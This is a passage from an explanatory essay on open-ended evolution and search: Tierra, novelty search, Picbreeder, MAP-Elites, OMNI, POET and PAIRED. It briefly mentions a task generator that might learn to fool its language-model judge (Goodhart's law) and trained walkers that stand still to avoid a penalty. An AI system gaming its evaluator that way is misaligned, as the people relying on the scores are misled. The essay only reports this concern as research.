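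Energy is another constraint. *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Oak Lab hopes to build an agent that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Sutton and Javed want it to have a trillion parameters. Javed concedes that this is impossible with current technology, because just holding them in memory would probably use more than 20 watts. He is counting on hardware improving over the next five to ten years.

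Erasing information also requires a minimum amount of energy. By a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Twenty watts would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures per second, far more than any such agent would need. But a learner whose memory is full has to erase old information to store anything new. At a fixed temperature, a finite supply of energy therefore allows only a finite amount of further learning.

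## Has artificial evolution in computers ever been open-ended?

Evolution on Earth has produced new kinds of organism for billions of years, although each organism has a limited memory and eventually dies. Since about 1990, artificial life researchers have tried to write programs that also keep producing new kinds of organism, a goal they call *open-ended evolution*. Several of these programs have surprised their designers, but none has clearly kept innovating as life has.

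### Tierra and Avida

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, thought earlier simulations of evolution were dead ends because their programmers had decided in advance which genes could exist and what counted as success. Tierra, which Ray (1991) described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, has no preset measure of success. Its creatures are short programs that copy themselves, and those that leave more copies become more common.

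Ray wrote the first creature by hand in 80 instructions. It finds its own beginning and end, works out its length, requests a block of memory of that size and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then gets its own simulated processor and does the same. The memory holds 60,000 instructions. When it is about 80% full, a "reaper" starts removing creatures, generally the oldest first, though creatures that make errors are removed sooner. Tierra flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so offspring sometimes differ from their parents.

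A creature can write only in its own memory, but it can run its neighbours' code, and this made parasites possible. In the first creature, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying routine and 1110 marks the end of the whole program. A single flipped bit turns the first pattern into the second. A creature with this mutation measures itself as 45 instructions long, so its offspring lack the copying routine and can't reproduce alone. But when one of them calls the missing routine, Tierra searches for the nearest matching pattern and runs the code there, which may belong to a neighbour. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

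Ray designed none of the adaptations that followed. Hosts with 79 instructions evolved resistance, and a 51-instruction parasite then evolved a way round it. Next came *hyper-parasites*, which exploited the parasites. When a parasite borrowed a hyper-parasite's copying routine, it lost control of its processor, which from then on copied the hyper-parasite. After the hyper-parasites had driven the parasites extinct, 61-instruction creatures appeared that could reproduce only beside similar neighbours, followed by 27-instruction cheats that exploited them.

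Ray's longest runs, which didn't favour creatures of any particular size, lasted up to 2.86 billion executed instructions, or about two days on the larger computers he used. The creatures stayed around 80 instructions long for at least 178 million executed instructions, and in one run for 1.44 billion. Then, within another one or two million, they grew to between 400 and 800 instructions long. The dominant sizes kept changing within that range, but Ray saw no lasting move beyond it. Two communities died out soon after outgrowing it, probably because of copying errors. At Tierra's mutation rate, a 1,000-instruction program picks up between 0.4 and 1 error per copy on average, compared with less than 0.1 for the first creature.

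Evolution could also make the creatures more efficient. The smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the first creature, according to the University of Delaware Messenger. But there is a limit to how short a self-copying program can get.

Avida, which was inspired by Tierra, brings back an objective. *Identifying Necessary Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros and Stanley, 2014) explains that Avida gives more processor time to creatures that can perform certain computations. A well-known 2003 study used Avida to show that complex abilities can evolve from simpler ones. But the designers choose the possible foods and the computations that earn a reward, so the rewards run out once the creatures can perform all of those computations.

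### Telling adaptation from luck

Ray could recognise a parasite by reading its code, but comparing different systems requires a common measure. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) proposed one in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*. They gave every genotype (a distinct genetic program) a counter that went up by one for each time step the genotype survived. Useful genotypes should last longer, so a high count suggests adaptation.

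Some genotypes last a long time by luck, so Bedau and his co-authors ran a "neutral shadow" beside each simulation. Whenever a creature was born or died in the real run, the same happened in the shadow, but with the parent or victim chosen at random. A genotype counted only if it lasted longer than luck would explain. In one run of five million steps, the threshold was about 210,000 steps.

They sorted systems into three classes using these *activity statistics*:

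| Class | Diversity | New adaptations | Average activity per genotype or family | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptive activity | Bounded | None | Zero | Every neutral shadow; Echo at some settings |
| Bounded activity | Bounded | Continuing | Bounded | Echo at other settings |
| Unbounded activity | Unbounded | Continuing | Bounded | The fossil record |

Echo is a simulation by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. When mutation was almost absent or almost certain, Echo did no better than its shadow. At moderate mutation rates, when agents interacted often, it kept producing adaptations but its diversity stopped growing. The fossil data came from two databases, one covering 7,111 families of organisms from all kingdoms and the other 3,358 families of marine animals.

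The comparison was slightly unfair to Echo. The fossils had no neutral shadow, because Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family that left fossils must have been well adapted. They also acknowledged that recent fossils are easier to find than old ones, which makes diversity appear to rise more than it did.

Their definition of "unbounded" is also oddly demanding, since it requires diversity to grow at least in proportion to time. A world that forever replaced its species with better ones would count as bounded if the number of species stayed the same. Any world with fixed memory must eventually fail the test, because it can hold only so many creatures. Tierra's memory has room for about 2,700, even if each has only 22 instructions. A simulated world called Geb later passed the test, the only one to have done so by 2014 according to Soros and Stanley. But passing can only mean that Geb's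 diversity was still growing when the runs ended, and they add that nobody has claimed Geb matches nature.

A later toolbox, MODES (Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems), measures change, novelty, diversity and complexity separately, so a system can do well on one and badly on another. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* argues that some of these measures make sense only in Avida. It also criticises activity statistics for ignoring new functions that existing components can acquire. For example, feathers that first kept animals warm might later help them fly.

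### Four conditions and a world to test them

Soros and Stanley tried to work out what the artificial worlds were missing. They proposed four conditions that any open-ended evolutionary system must meet:

1. Creatures must pass some non-trivial test, the *minimal criterion*, before they can reproduce. On Earth, they have to build and maintain working reproductive machinery.
2. New creatures must create new ways to pass the test, as trees did for giraffes.
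3. Creatures must decide for themselves how and where to interact with the world.
4. The way the system represents creatures must not limit their size or complexity.

They built a world called Chromaria to test these conditions. Each creature is a coloured shape with a neural network that controls its movement based on the ground it sees nearby. A creature gets one chance to "plant" itself, and succeeds if its colours are close enough to those of the ground. At first, only the world's coloured borders offer a match. But planted creatures become part of the ground, so a new colour gives later creatures somewhere new to plant. Creatures do not compete, and every one that plants itself eventually reproduces.

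To remove the second condition, Soros and Stanley made the creatures unable to see each other. They compared ten such runs with ten normal ones, each lasting 50,000 reproductions. In every normal run, the creatures spread beyond their starting area and developed new colours, which never happened in the altered runs. The creatures' paths also varied more in the normal runs, 2.5 times as much in one version of the world and 3.4 times as much in another. This difference is partly expected, because creatures that can plant on each other have more places to go. The measure also gives only one figure for a whole run, so it can't show whether novelty was slowing down by the end.

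Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) tested the first condition in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*. They ran Chromaria 50 times for 350,000 reproductions, either requiring a colour match of 95%, 87.5% or 75% before a creature could reproduce, or letting every creature reproduce. Evolution stagnated both when the criterion was very strict and when there was none. Between these extremes, the population diversified in an orderly way.

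These experiments are good evidence that the two conditions matter in Chromaria, but they can't show that every open-ended world needs them. Soros and Stanley also leave open whether the four conditions together are enough. Tierra arguably meets at least the first two, since its creatures have to copy themselves and its hosts made parasites possible, but it still stopped producing much that was new.

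### Joining small parts into larger wholes

*Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) reviews the family of models of that name, which focuses on the fourth condition. In these models, particles can join into larger patterns, which then replicate as units. With 1,000 types of particle, there are 1,000 ways to fill one cell of a grid but a billion ways to fill a row of three. Sayama calls this jump in the size of the search space a "cardinality leap".

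The system also needs an evaluator that can score patterns nobody has foreseen. It uses a *hash function*, which turns an input of any size into a number that looks random but is always the same for that input. In the latest version, the computer picks two occupied cells at random and scores the connected patterns they belong to. The higher-scoring pattern copies itself over the other, with some cells dying or mutating during copying.

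Horiguchi and Sayama credit this version with unbounded growth in complexity, but the results of their longer runs don't clearly support this. On square grids up to 300 cells wide, the patterns settled at an average of two or three cells and stayed there for 20,000 steps. On grids at least 320 cells wide, a single giant pattern took over in at least half of the runs, typically filling about 65% of the grid. A large pattern has more cells for the computer to pick, so it enters more contests and gets copied more often, whatever its score. On small grids, the edges cut off a growing pattern before it can take over. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges, giants appeared in 29 of 30 runs, even on grids only 200 cells wide.

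On the small grids, the number of distinct patterns was still rising at the end. But a grid 200 cells wide has 40,000 cells, so it can make at most 800 million copies in 20,000 steps, fewer than the billion possible rows of three. The count could therefore keep rising even if the only new patterns were rearrangements of tiny ones.

The hash function makes further progress hard because changing one cell changes the score unpredictably, so finding a good pattern barely helps in finding a better one. Horiguchi and Sayama suggest trying other evaluators, including language models.

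They had some success with a different change on a grid 100 cells wide. They let the outcome of some contests depend on the particular pair of patterns, so that A could beat B, B beat C and C beat A, as in rock-paper-scissors. This made it harder for one pattern to dominate. The runs explored the most patterns when about 40% of contests worked this way. When all contests did, patterns stayed small.

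### A society that changes its own problems

Human technology is another process that seems to keep innovating. Winters and Charbonneau (2025) model it in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution* with two strings of 0s and 1s. One stands for a society's technology and the other for its needs, problems and goals. The closer the match, the more effective the technology. Effectiveness, *E*, is 1 minus the number of single-digit edits needed to turn one string into the other, divided by the length of the longer string. The society then earns

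resources = (length of problem string × *E*) − (length of technology string × (1 − *E*))

For example, if the technology is 1011 and the problem string is 10110, one edit turns the first into the second, so *E* is 0.8 and the society earns 5 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 3.2 units. Resources determine how many changes the society can try in the next generation. Each change adds, removes or flips one digit in one of the strings. The society accepts some changes at random and others only if they improve the match.

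Winters and Charbonneau ran 1,000 simulations at each setting, starting with strings of two digits. About 98% of runs ended because the society ran out of resources. At the best setting for survival, 11.4% lasted the full 10,000 generations. Too much randomness broke the strings apart, while too little usually left them stuck at about 11 digits. But some runs crossed a threshold beyond which growth became self-reinforcing, because longer strings brought more resources and so more chances to find useful additions. Some of these runs reached the simulation's limit of 10,000 digits.

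Those societies were still growing when the simulation stopped them, but the model makes growth easier by assuming that every extra digit in the problem string raises the maximum resources by one unit. In reality, solving a new problem may take more resources than it yields. The digits also don't represent anything in particular, so a society with 9,000 of them has no identifiable invention that a society with 1,000 lacks.

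Growing size is therefore a poor substitute for the novelty that artificial life researchers wanted. One of Ray's runs that favoured large creatures produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions, but the most interesting inventions in Tierra were shorter than the creature he started with. Soros and Stanley argue that endless novelty must eventually bring greater complexity, because each level of complexity offers a limited number of possibilities. That is true in the long run, but as the three-cell patterns show, even a very low level can offer more possibilities than an experiment has time to try.

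### Is life itself open-ended?

Nobody knows whether biological evolution is unlimited. The fossils that Bedau and colleagues studied cover about 570 million years, but their definition of "unbounded" is about what happens as time goes to infinity. If diversity leveled off in another 500 million years, the record so far could look the same. Earth also has a finite amount of matter, so if Banzhaf and colleagues are right about finite systems, life here can't innovate forever.

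But artificial worlds could do much better than they have without matching an infinite process. Evolution in Tierra levelled off within days, while evolution on Earth has continued for nearly four billion years with no clear sign of saturation. Part of the difference may be that nobody has run an artificial world for nearly as long or on nearly the same scale. Soros and Stanley doubt that time is all that's missing, and Chromaria gives them some support. When its creatures couldn't create opportunities for each other, evolution stalled near the starting point, while in normal runs of the same length it kept spreading.

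## How can a system search without a fixed goal?

The designers of Tierra and Chromaria built worlds and hoped that evolution would fill them with new forms. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) proposed a simpler method called novelty search, which rewards a program only for doing things it has not done before. Lehman and Stanley argued that even people with a definite goal should sometimes use novelty search, because aiming straight at a goal can stop a search from reaching it.

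A finger trap shows how a fixed goal can mislead a search. The trap is a woven tube that grips harder when you pull your fingers apart, so to escape you first have to push them together. A program that scored each move by how far apart the fingers were would reject the only move that works. A problem is *deceptive* in this sense if the steps that raise the score lead away from the solution.

The push is a *stepping stone*, useful mainly because it leads to something better. An objective rewards a stepping stone only if the stepping stone itself scores well. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley argue that the more ambitious an objective is, the less guidance it gives. For example, a score for flight would have given no credit to the first feathers.

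### Novelty search

The designer first chooses a way to describe each candidate's behaviour as a list of numbers, so that the program can measure how far apart two behaviours are. The program then repeats three steps:

1. Test each new candidate and record its behaviour.
2. Find the *k* most similar behaviours among the other current candidates and an archive of earlier ones. The average distance to them is the candidate's novelty score.
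3. Breed new candidates from those with the highest scores, and add any behaviour that scores above a threshold to the archive.

If μ₁ to μₖ are the *k* nearest behaviours to *x*, the score is

ρ(*x*) = [dist(*x*, μ₁) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)] / *k*

Suppose the candidates are robots in a maze, and a robot's behaviour is the place where it stops. Earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (4, 0). The goal is at (6, 0), just behind a wall. Robot A stops against the wall at (5, 0), while robot B turns off and stops at (0, 4). With *k* = 2, their scores are

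ρ(A) = (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5

ρ(B) = (4 + 5) / 2 = 4.5

An objective based on closeness to the goal would favour A, which is 1 unit away, over B, at about 7.2 units. Novelty search favours B. Once B is in the archive, robots that stop near it get lower novelty scores. A robot that stops at (0, 5) would have scored about 5.4 before B was added, but scores 3 afterwards.

Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots controlled by small neural networks. They evolved the networks with an algorithm called NEAT, which starts with very simple networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. They changed only the reward. In a hard maze with dead ends near the goal, rewarding closeness to the goal produced a successful robot in 3 of 40 runs. Choosing parents at random succeeded in 4 runs, and novelty search in 39. In an easier maze, both rewards worked every time, but rewarding closeness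 took an average of 56,334 trials and rewarding novelty took 18,274.

They also evolved two-legged robots that had 15 simulated seconds to walk as far as they could. Most early networks made the robot fall over, so an objective based on distance favoured whichever fell furthest. Novelty search recorded the robot's position every second. Once it had tried the different ways of falling, it could find something new only by keeping the robot upright. Over 50 runs, its best robots walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for robots bred for distance. Its best robot overall walked 13.7 metres, about twice as far as the best one bred for distance.

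These results depended on a behaviour measure that a person had fitted to the task. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs. Under that measure, two robots on opposite sides of the goal could count as behaving the same way.

The maze's walls also helped novelty search, because a robot that can't get round them soon runs out of new places to stop. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could score highly for novelty by wandering off in slightly different directions. Novelty search then reached the goal in only 5 of 100 runs, though rewarding closeness to the goal did no better, succeeding in 2. *Particle Swarm Optimization based on Novelty Search* (2022) cites a finding that novelty search eventually behaves like uniform random sampling of the space of behaviours. Such sampling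 can cover a small maze but not a large open area.

Novelty search could keep going in the closed maze long after it found the goal. The program stored the robot's stopping places precisely enough to distinguish roughly 2⁴⁸, or 280 trillion, of them. But Lehman and Stanley admit that a person would find little interest in a robot stopping somewhere slightly different.

### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder was a website where people, rather than a formula, decided which images to keep. A user saw 15 images, picked one or more as parents, and received a new generation of mutated offspring. Users could publish an image they liked, and others could breed from it. A small neural network generated each image by taking the coordinates of each point and its distance from the centre, and returning the point's brightness or colour.

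The best-known image is a skull, which took 74 generations to evolve. Its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and users chose them for their own appeal. *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011) tested whether evolution could find such images again if they were the objective. The experiments used the same kind of network and the same algorithm, NEAT, but a computer selected images by how closely they resembled the target. Each run had 150 images per generation and up to 30,000 generations.

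| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of resemblance wouldn't have helped. The eye's early ancestors look nothing like an eye, so a stricter measure would have been even more likely to reject them.

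The comparison is lopsided, however. The computer had to produce one particular skull, whereas the Picbreeder users only had to find something they liked, and thousands of other images would have done. Woolley and Stanley accept that a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch, but reply that the real achievement is the whole collection. That is reasonable, but it means the experiment shows that resemblance to a distant target is a poor guide to the early steps, not that someone who wants a skull should stop trying to make one.

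### Better-organised networks

Even the successful copies had clumsier networks. The original crescent used 7 neurons, while the copies used about 20 on average. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune, Lehman, Stanley and colleagues trained a network to draw the Picbreeder skull using gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting all of a network's weights to reduce its error. Its image looked identical to the original, but the two networks worked very differently inside.

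The Picbreeder network used much the same machinery for both sides of the skull, and separate neurons handled features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight could open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network showed no symmetry until its final layer, and changing any one weight distorted the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the Picbreeder network's organisation *unified* and *factored*, and the trained network's *fractured* and *entangled*. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) reports that the trained copy of a Picbreeder butterfly was also fractured and entangled.

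A well-organised network is a better stepping stone for open-ended search. Small changes to the Picbreeder skull produce other plausible skulls, while small changes to the copy mostly produce a mess. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) explains that Picbreeder favours networks whose mutations lead to varied images that people find compelling. Gradient descent does not favour such networks.

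The evidence covers only a few images, and having an objective wasn't the only difference between the networks. The Picbreeder networks also started small and grew, and people did the selecting. Kumar and colleagues don't claim that Picbreeder's method is better overall, and they leave open whether gradient descent could produce tidy networks if it were used to seek novelty instead of a fixed goal. Their evidence about language models is weaker. For example, GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers, but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. Later models may do better on such questions without being any tidier inside.

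### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search ignores quality. *Quality-diversity* methods instead look for a collection of artifacts that are both good and different from each other. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) introduced MAP-Elites, one of the simplest of these methods.

Suppose an engineer wants fast robots of many shapes. She divides height into ten bands and weight into ten, which gives a grid of 100 cells. MAP-Elites tests some random designs and puts each in the cell for its height and weight. It then picks an occupied cell at random, makes a mutated copy of the robot there, and tests the copy. If the cell for the copy's height and weight is empty or holds a slower robot, the copy takes that cell. A tall, light robot that walks at 2 metres per second might produce a short, heavy copy that walks at only 0.5. An ordinary search for speed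 would discard the copy, but MAP-Elites keeps it if it is the fastest short, heavy robot so far.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on neural networks that had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina. The grid sorted networks by connection cost and modularity. MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than the alternatives, and its best network also beat the best from an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance. The best networks often had ancestors in distant parts of the grid, so networks in one region had served as stepping stones to another. Mouret and Clune described these experiments as preliminary.

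The method can't create new kinds of cell, so Mouret and Clune say it "cannot exhibit open-ended evolution". A second experiment, on simulated soft robots, used a grid of 128 by 128, or 16,384, cells. Once a program has filled every cell it can reach, it can only improve the robots already there. A designer could add more features, but ten features with ten bands each would make ten billion cells, and filling a cell takes at least one test. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) point out that the number of tests needed is a problem even on ordinary grids. They reduced it by exploiting what the best designs have in common, but the person setting up the search still chooses the features.

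### Asking a model what is interesting

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) used a foundation model to make part of this choice, because training on human writing gives such models some sense of what people find interesting.

OMNI trains an agent on a large set of tasks. It favours tasks on which the agent's success rate has recently changed, since this suggests that the agent is learning them. But an agent can keep improving at trivial variations, such as new ways to arrange cutlery. OMNI therefore prompts a language model with a list of the tasks the agent already does well, and uses it to predict which others people would find interesting. It multiplies the weight of any task classified as boring by 0.001, so the agent rarely practises it.

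Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 dull ones, such as collecting a certain amount of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. They also used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, and a simulated kitchen where GPT-4 invented the tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had done them. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

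| How the system chose tasks | Crafter, interesting tasks | Crafter, interesting and dull tasks | BabyAI | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 | 4 | 2 |
| By learning progress and a language model's judgement | 14 | 82 | 8 | 13 |

The improvement is large, but the researchers had decided in advance which Crafter tasks were boring, and these were repeats of the interesting tasks. Recognising a repeat is much easier than recognising a stepping stone whose value nobody knows yet. In the kitchen, the other two methods used randomly generated tasks, many of which were too hard, so some of OMNI's advantage may come from GPT-4's tasks being easier rather than more interesting.

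A deeper objection is that the judge's standard for what is interesting comes from people and stays fixed during the run. If stepping stones rarely look promising, as Lehman and Stanley argue, a judge that relies on what people have already found interesting may reject the most important ones. Zhang and colleagues also worry about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A task generator trained to score well with the judge might learn to produce tasks that the judge wrongly rates as interesting. They suggest updating the judge with new human ratings, but then people would have to keep supplying the standard. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) has a model compare each new task with the most similar ones in an archive, which helps to catch repeats but doesn't change the model's standard.

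Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, tested borrowed taste by rebuilding Picbreeder with AI models in place of the users. The models viewed the images and chose which to breed, publish and rate. At first they published quickly and ended their sessions, so the researchers made them continue for 20 generations. The researchers found the human users' collection more evocative and diverse than the models'. People had got from a face to a car by way of an eye and a frog, while the models got from an abstract bird to a car by way of car parts (a seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament).

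Selection by the models seems to have added almost no visual variety. Their images scored 0.614 on a measure of spread, compared with 0.612 for random selection. The models did, however, do better than chance at producing recognisable objects. Making a quarter of their actions random raised the spread to 0.638, and drawing on 1,000 different personalities raised it to 0.665, though the extra personalities also filled the archive with more noisy, nondescript images. Giving the models a memory of ten earlier steps instead of one lowered the spread to 0.512.

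### Changing the tasks along with the models

A system can avoid a fixed grid if it describes each artifact by its performance on a set of tasks and keeps changing those tasks. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, AC/DC, in which the artifacts are language models.

AC/DC starts with at least three specialised versions of the same base model. It makes new models by blending the weights of two parents and adding some noise. Each new model attempts the current tasks, and AC/DC records which ones it passes and fails. It keeps the best model and the others whose results differ most from those of better models. Meanwhile, a larger "scientist" model writes new tasks based on old ones, making them harder or easier depending on how many models pass. The system removes tasks that are too similar to earlier ones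 or that no model can solve.

Dai and colleagues tested groups of eight evolved models on standard benchmarks and counted a question as solved if any of the eight got it right. On average across four model families, the groups scored 10.2 percentage points higher than a single larger model from the same family. But the larger model had only one attempt at each question. The groups' advantage was only 2.0 points over an ordinary model that answered each question eight times. When the groups had to settle on one answer, they scored 0.25 points lower than the larger model.

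Changing the tasks helped. Groups of eight covered about 3.6% more when the tasks evolved than when the researchers used a fixed set of synthetic tasks. Three reviewers judged 69% of a sample of the new tasks to be unlike standard benchmarks, compared with 10% of tasks taken from those benchmarks.

AC/DC still has a fixed judge, because the scientist model never changes. Its models gain new skills mostly by recombining the skills of the original models, which limits what the system can develop. Dai and colleagues stopped their runs after a set number of steps and leave open whether innovation would continue at the same rate in much longer runs.

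### When an objective works better

Lehman and Stanley don't claim that novelty search is better in general. It doesn't reward improving a solution after finding it, so they suggest handing its best results to a method with an objective. Mouret and Clune's soft robots show the drawback of spreading effort widely. The fastest robot from MAP-Elites was not significantly faster than the fastest from two methods that selected for speed. In the cells that each method filled, the two that selected for speed also came closer to the best known design. They used all their tests on a few kinds of robot, while MAP-Elites divided the same number among far more.

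Whether an objective is deceptive also depends on the search method and its starting point. NEAT never reproduced the Picbreeder skull, but gradient descent did so with the skull as its explicit target when Kumar and colleagues gave it a layered version of the network that had originally drawn the skull. Gradient descent also failed on the original, irregular network structures.

A search can also combine objectives with novelty. In *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection*, Shahrzad, Fink and Miikkulainen (2018) looked for the smallest possible sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. This is a highly deceptive problem. They combined several objectives so that a candidate gained little by doing well on one and badly on the rest, then favoured novelty when selecting candidates. Their method found better networks than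 standard methods, and did so faster and more consistently. Novelty was probably more useful here than in the open maze because the objectives had already ruled out most useless kinds of novelty.

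## Can a system keep generating new environments to learn in?

However a program searches a maze that never changes, it soon has little left to learn there. A system that built its own mazes might avoid this, if the mazes were suitable. A chess beginner learns most from opponents who are slightly better. The beginner would lose to grandmasters and beat small children whatever moves they played, so the results wouldn't show which moves were good. Psychologists call the range of tasks just beyond a learner's present ability the *zone of proximal development*. An open-ended learner would need a *curriculum*, or sequence of training tasks, that keeps moving ahead of it.

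### Pairing terrains with walkers

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, generated such a curriculum for simulated two-legged walkers. A small neural network controls each walker's four joints, using sensors that include ten distance measurements. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A walker solves a terrain by reaching the far end with a score of at least 230.

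POET starts with flat ground and one untrained walker. It builds up a list of terrains, each paired with its own walker, by repeating four operations, some of them only every so many rounds:

1. Copy terrains whose walkers score at least 200, and change the copies at random. A change might make the stumps taller, the gaps wider or the ground rougher.
2. Test a walker on each new terrain. Discard the terrain if the score is below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Of the rest, add the most unusual to the list. When the list is full, the oldest terrains drop out.
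3. Train every walker a little on its own terrain.
4. Try the walkers on each other's terrains. If a visitor beats the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

In one POET run, practice on stumps unexpectedly made a walker better on flat ground. The walker first learned to shuffle across flat ground in a crouch. At round 400, POET made a copy of the terrain with small stumps, where the crouching walker kept stumbling. Over several hundred rounds, it learned to stand up and jump. At round 1,175, POET moved this upright walker back to the flat ground, where it eventually scored 349. The original crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

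Wang and colleagues took five terrains that POET had solved and trained new walkers directly on each, using the same training method. The best of five attempts on each terrain scored between 13.6 and 39.6, far below 230. Many walkers stopped in front of an obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. They also tried a hand-made curriculum that started on flat ground and approached the target terrain in small steps, with as much computation as POET had used. This curriculum often worked for the easiest of three classes of target, but not for the two harder ones.

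These comparisons favour POET, because the researchers chose the targets from terrains it had already solved. They don't show how often POET would reach a terrain chosen in advance, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee doing so. A fairer test compared two versions of POET that made their own terrains, one with transfers between terrains and one without. The version without transfers solved no terrains in the hardest class.

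### A wider choice of terrain

The 2019 runs lasted up to 25,200 rounds, or about ten days on 256 processor cores. They could vary only a few hand-picked features, such as the height of stumps and the width of gaps. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced these features with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. Similar networks generate Picbreeder's images. NEAT can keep adding to the network, so in theory the network can describe any landscape.

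This made it harder to tell whether a terrain was new, since there was no longer a short list of features to compare. Enhanced POET instead ranks all its past and present walkers on each terrain, and treats two terrains as different if the rankings differ. For example, a walker that keeps one leg raised wastes energy on flat ground and may come last there, but it may come first among tall stumps. The ranking method works for any kind of environment, but on the original terrains it took about 82% more training to reach the same variety and difficulty.

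Wang and colleagues also introduced a running count of novel environments created and solved, called ANNECS. A terrain counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard for every walker the run has produced so far, and if some walker eventually solves it. For the original POET, the count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. For Enhanced POET, it rose slightly more slowly after 30,000 rounds but was still rising when the runs ended at 60,000. Each run took about 12 days on 750 cores.

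The researchers attribute the slowdown to harder terrains needing more training, not to a shortage of new terrains, but they did not publish the data behind this explanation. They still expect the count to flatten eventually, because a two-legged walker can physically cross only so many obstacle courses. The algorithm can keep changing the terrain, but it can't change the walker's body, the laws of physics or the task of reaching the other end.

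### Regret and the three players of PAIRED

POET finds terrains of the right difficulty by making many and discarding most. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) wanted a program to learn to build suitable environments. In *unsupervised environment design*, a person specifies what can vary, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and an algorithm chooses the settings.

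Choosing at random rarely produces anything like a real maze. Rewarding the builder when the learner fails is worse, because the builder can simply wall off the exit. Dennis and colleagues instead reward the builder for *regret*, the difference between the best possible score in an environment and the learner's actual score:

regret = best possible score − learner's score

Suppose that reaching the exit earns up to 100 points, with more for getting there quickly. A learner that hasn't yet worked out how to go round walls might do as follows:

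| Maze | Best possible score | Learner's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| One wall in the way | 85 | 10 | 75 |
| Long winding path | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Exit walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The builder's reward is regret, the gap between the best possible score on a maze and the learner's score. It gets no reward for a maze that is impossible or that the learner has mastered. Among mazes the learner still fails, one with a single wall gives the most reward, because the best possible score is higher on an easy maze. Once the learner can get round one wall, the regret on that maze disappears and the builder has to try something harder.

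The best possible score is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second learner. In their method, PAIRED, the *protagonist* is the agent they want to train, the *antagonist* is the second learner, and the *adversary* builds the mazes. The adversary and the antagonist are both trained to increase the gap between the antagonist's score and the protagonist's, while the protagonist is trained to reduce it.

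Dennis and colleagues tested the protagonists on difficult, unfamiliar mazes designed by a person. The protagonists solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and another called Maze in 18%. Agents trained against a builder that was rewarded when they failed solved them in 10% and 0% of trials. Agents trained on random layouts solved neither.

The second learner is also a weakness, because if both learners fail a maze that has a solution, the estimated regret is zero and the adversary gets no reward for building more like it. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that current estimates of regret generally miss challenging environments, and more so as environments get larger. It proposes a better estimate and more frequent feedback for the builder.

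Dennis and colleagues prove that if the three players reach an equilibrium in which neither the protagonist alone nor the other two together can do better by changing strategy, the protagonist's worst-case regret is as small as possible. This is good for a robot that has to cope with surprises, but less encouraging for endless learning, because a learner at that equilibrium has nothing more to gain from the mazes its builder can make. The builder can't add a new kind of object or change the rules.

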